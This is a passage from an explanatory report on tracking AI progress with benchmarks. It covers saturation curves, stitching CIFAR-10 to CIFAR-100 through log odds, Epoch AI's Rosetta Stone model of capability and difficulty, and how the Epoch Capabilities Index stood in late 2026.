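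Cleaning the names made the results easier to combine, but it didn't add missing papers. Blagec and colleagues infer high coverage of the field from the site's many contributors and its automatic extraction. They also tested the graph by using it to label more than 450 biomedical datasets and benchmarks. That test shows the graph has categories for most tasks, but it doesn't measure how many published scores are missing.

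Ott and colleagues used a later version of the graph, with data exported in July 2022. They sorted record series by shape and kept only series with at least five entries spread over at least a year. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in the study, 654 passed this filter, or about 17%. Some had several metrics, so there were 1,079 series in all. A program that groups similar curves divided them into three clusters:

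- 460 series grew fairly continuously.
- 378 came close to their final level early and then improved little.
- 241 stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply.

To compare benchmarks with different metrics, the researchers expressed each improvement as a share of the total rise from the first result A to the last record M:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A),

where Rᵢ is the i-th record. In Benenson's CIFAR-10 series the total rise is 16.53 points, so 2012 accounts for 64% of it, 2013 for 1%, 2014 for 18% and 2015 for 17%.

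These shares depend on when the table ends. If Benenson had stopped in 2013, the 2012 record would account for 98% of the rise, and CIFAR-10 would appear to have reached its limit. Ott and colleagues acknowledge that a flat curve can mean the benchmark is exhausted, methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest. The curve also flattens when volunteers stop adding results.

In language tasks, large relative improvements clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. The researchers suggest that language systems improved sharply then, before the benchmarks became saturated. Overall, they found no regular pattern and describe progress on individual tasks as unpredictable. They say their analyses are mainly meant to explain how people use benchmarks, and only secondarily how capable AI has become. That limit is sensible because, although scaling each benchmark to its own total rise makes the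 shapes comparable, a 1% share could be a breakthrough on one benchmark and a rounding difference on another.

### Joining benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. CIFAR-10 was unusual in lasting about a decade. A longer series therefore requires stitching, which means combining an old, easy benchmark with a newer, harder one.

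Joining the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 curves end to end would show a false decline in image classifiers. The best accuracy on Benenson's page was 96.53% for CIFAR-10 but 75.72% for CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-100 is harder. Comparing the two sets of scores requires systems that researchers have tested on both benchmarks.

A simple method uses the log odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. Suppose a system's log odds on a benchmark equal the system's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. If the same system has scores on two benchmarks, subtracting the log odds on one from the log odds on the other cancels the ability and leaves the difference in difficulty.

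Benenson's tables contain enough results to try this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout networks (2013) | 90.65% | 61.43% | 1.81 |
| Network in network (2014) | 91.2% | 64.32% | 1.75 |
| Exponential linear units (2015) | 93.45% | 75.72% | 1.52 |

On average, the log odds of a correct answer are 1.69 higher on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The residual network with 1,001 layers, which came out after Benenson's last update, scored 77.29% on CIFAR-100. Adding 1.69 to the log odds of that score predicts 94.9% on CIFAR-10, and the actual score was 95.38%.

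Other papers would have given a worse prediction. The all-convolutional network has a difference of 2.40, perhaps because its developers used different augmentation on the two benchmarks. A prediction based on that paper alone would have been 97.4% accuracy, which implies little more than half the actual error. Stitching therefore needs many shared systems, so that differences in how researchers ran each test average out.

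A fair number of papers appear in more than one of the old image classification tables. The next table shows how many of Benenson's machine results on each benchmark come from a paper that also has a CIFAR-10 entry.

| Benchmark | Results from papers also listed under CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 27 of 31 |
| SVHN | 14 of 16 |
| MNIST | 20 of 50 |
| STL-10 | 7 of 18 |

The overlap is weakest in the early years, where a long series most needs it. MNIST has the oldest results, but none of its 20 entries from before 2012 has a counterpart under CIFAR-10. The later papers that appear in both tables help little because MNIST was nearly saturated by then, and an MNIST score in that range is almost no guide to how well a method would do on CIFAR-10. For example, a shallow network from 2015 had an MNIST error of 0.37% and fractional max-pooling had 0.32%, a difference of five images, but their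 CIFAR-10 accuracies were 75.86% and 96.53%.

Results on different benchmarks in the same paper also may not come from exactly the same system, because researchers normally trained a new network for each benchmark and often changed its settings. Fractional max-pooling, for example, used far more runs per image on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

Tables for different types of task usually had no systems in common. An image classifier from 2015, for example, could not translate a sentence. No chain of shared systems connects Benenson's page to the translation table on NLP-progress, so readers can't tell from the scores whether vision or translation improved faster on a common scale.

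### Epoch AI's statistical method

Models that can attempt many kinds of test made broader stitching possible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They fitted the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. With α set to 1, this is the same calculation as in the CIFAR example.

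The program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models connect them. The researchers dropped every model with three or fewer scores, because they connect the benchmarks poorly. Shifting all the capabilities and difficulties by the same amount doesn't change the predicted scores, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to zero. They also fixed its slope at 1.

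The model uses no release dates or information about computing power, yet the best capability scores rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers also tested for a change of pace and found that the rate nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, in simulations without any acceleration, the same test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, which weakens this evidence.

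Ho and colleagues point out other weaknesses. A single number can't describe a model that is good at programming and poor at interpreting images. Their results probably overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

The assumption of a single ability is still reasonable as a rough summary. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

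The meaning of the scale is harder to defend. Ho and colleagues relate capability (C) to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete: time = exp(3.69C − 4.58). A steady gain of 0.55 units a year then means that the tasks a model can complete become 7.6 times longer every year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the nearly straight line and the exponential curve are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither really measures capability. CIFAR-10 had a smaller version of this problem, since progress slowed when measured in points but sped up when measured in error rates.

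### The Capabilities Index in late 2026

Epoch AI applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores arrive. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* and *Methodology* show how the index has changed since the 2025 paper.

| | 2025 paper | Index in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
| Models | 179 | 264 |
| Scores needed per model | Four | Four between 10% and 90% |
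| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian, with a range of plausible values for each model |
| Fixed points of the scale | Difficulty of WinoGrande = 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |

The stricter rule on scores addresses the problem with MNIST, since a score near 0% or 100% reveals little about a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's trend data from September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem before they answer. The rate for non-reasoning models was six points a year.

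The index has several kinds of data that the volunteer tables lacked. Researchers usually test one finished model on many benchmarks, instead of training a new system for each. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, and another 32 come from outside leaderboards. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these sources report scores regardless of the outcome, which reduces the effect of developers publishing only their best results. Every model also has a release date.

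Epoch AI also corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in the tests. An early version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its three lower tiers. The highest possible score was therefore 57%, so Epoch AI adjusts a score of 40% to 70%. Volunteers could have made the same correction for CIFAR-10 only if someone had first counted its wrong labels.

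The remaining 14 benchmarks depend on scores from the developers' own reports, so they have much the same weakness as the old tables. Most are the older, easier tests, such as WinoGrande and a set of science questions from 2018. Extending the trend into the past would depend most on these benchmarks.

Epoch AI's index does not cover the years before 2020. It starts in 2023 because earlier models have too few scores, although Epoch AI hopes to add more. Even the 2023 estimates are often imprecise. For one small language model from April of that year, the plausible range is 33 to 72 points, which equals almost three years of progress at the recent rate.

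A commenter on Epoch AI's launch post suggested adding older, saturated benchmarks to extend the series backwards. This could work for some language models from 2018 and 2019 if they have scores on enough of the same tests. It would not add the image classifiers on Benenson's page. Testing current models on CIFAR-10 would create some overlap, but scores close to 100% would provide little information about the benchmark's difficulty.

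Running old systems on other benchmarks would provide better links. This requires working copies of the systems, and Gorman and Bedrick could not get some of their taggers to run. It also works only for tests that the old system can attempt, so an old tagger could be tested on new sentences but not on science questions.
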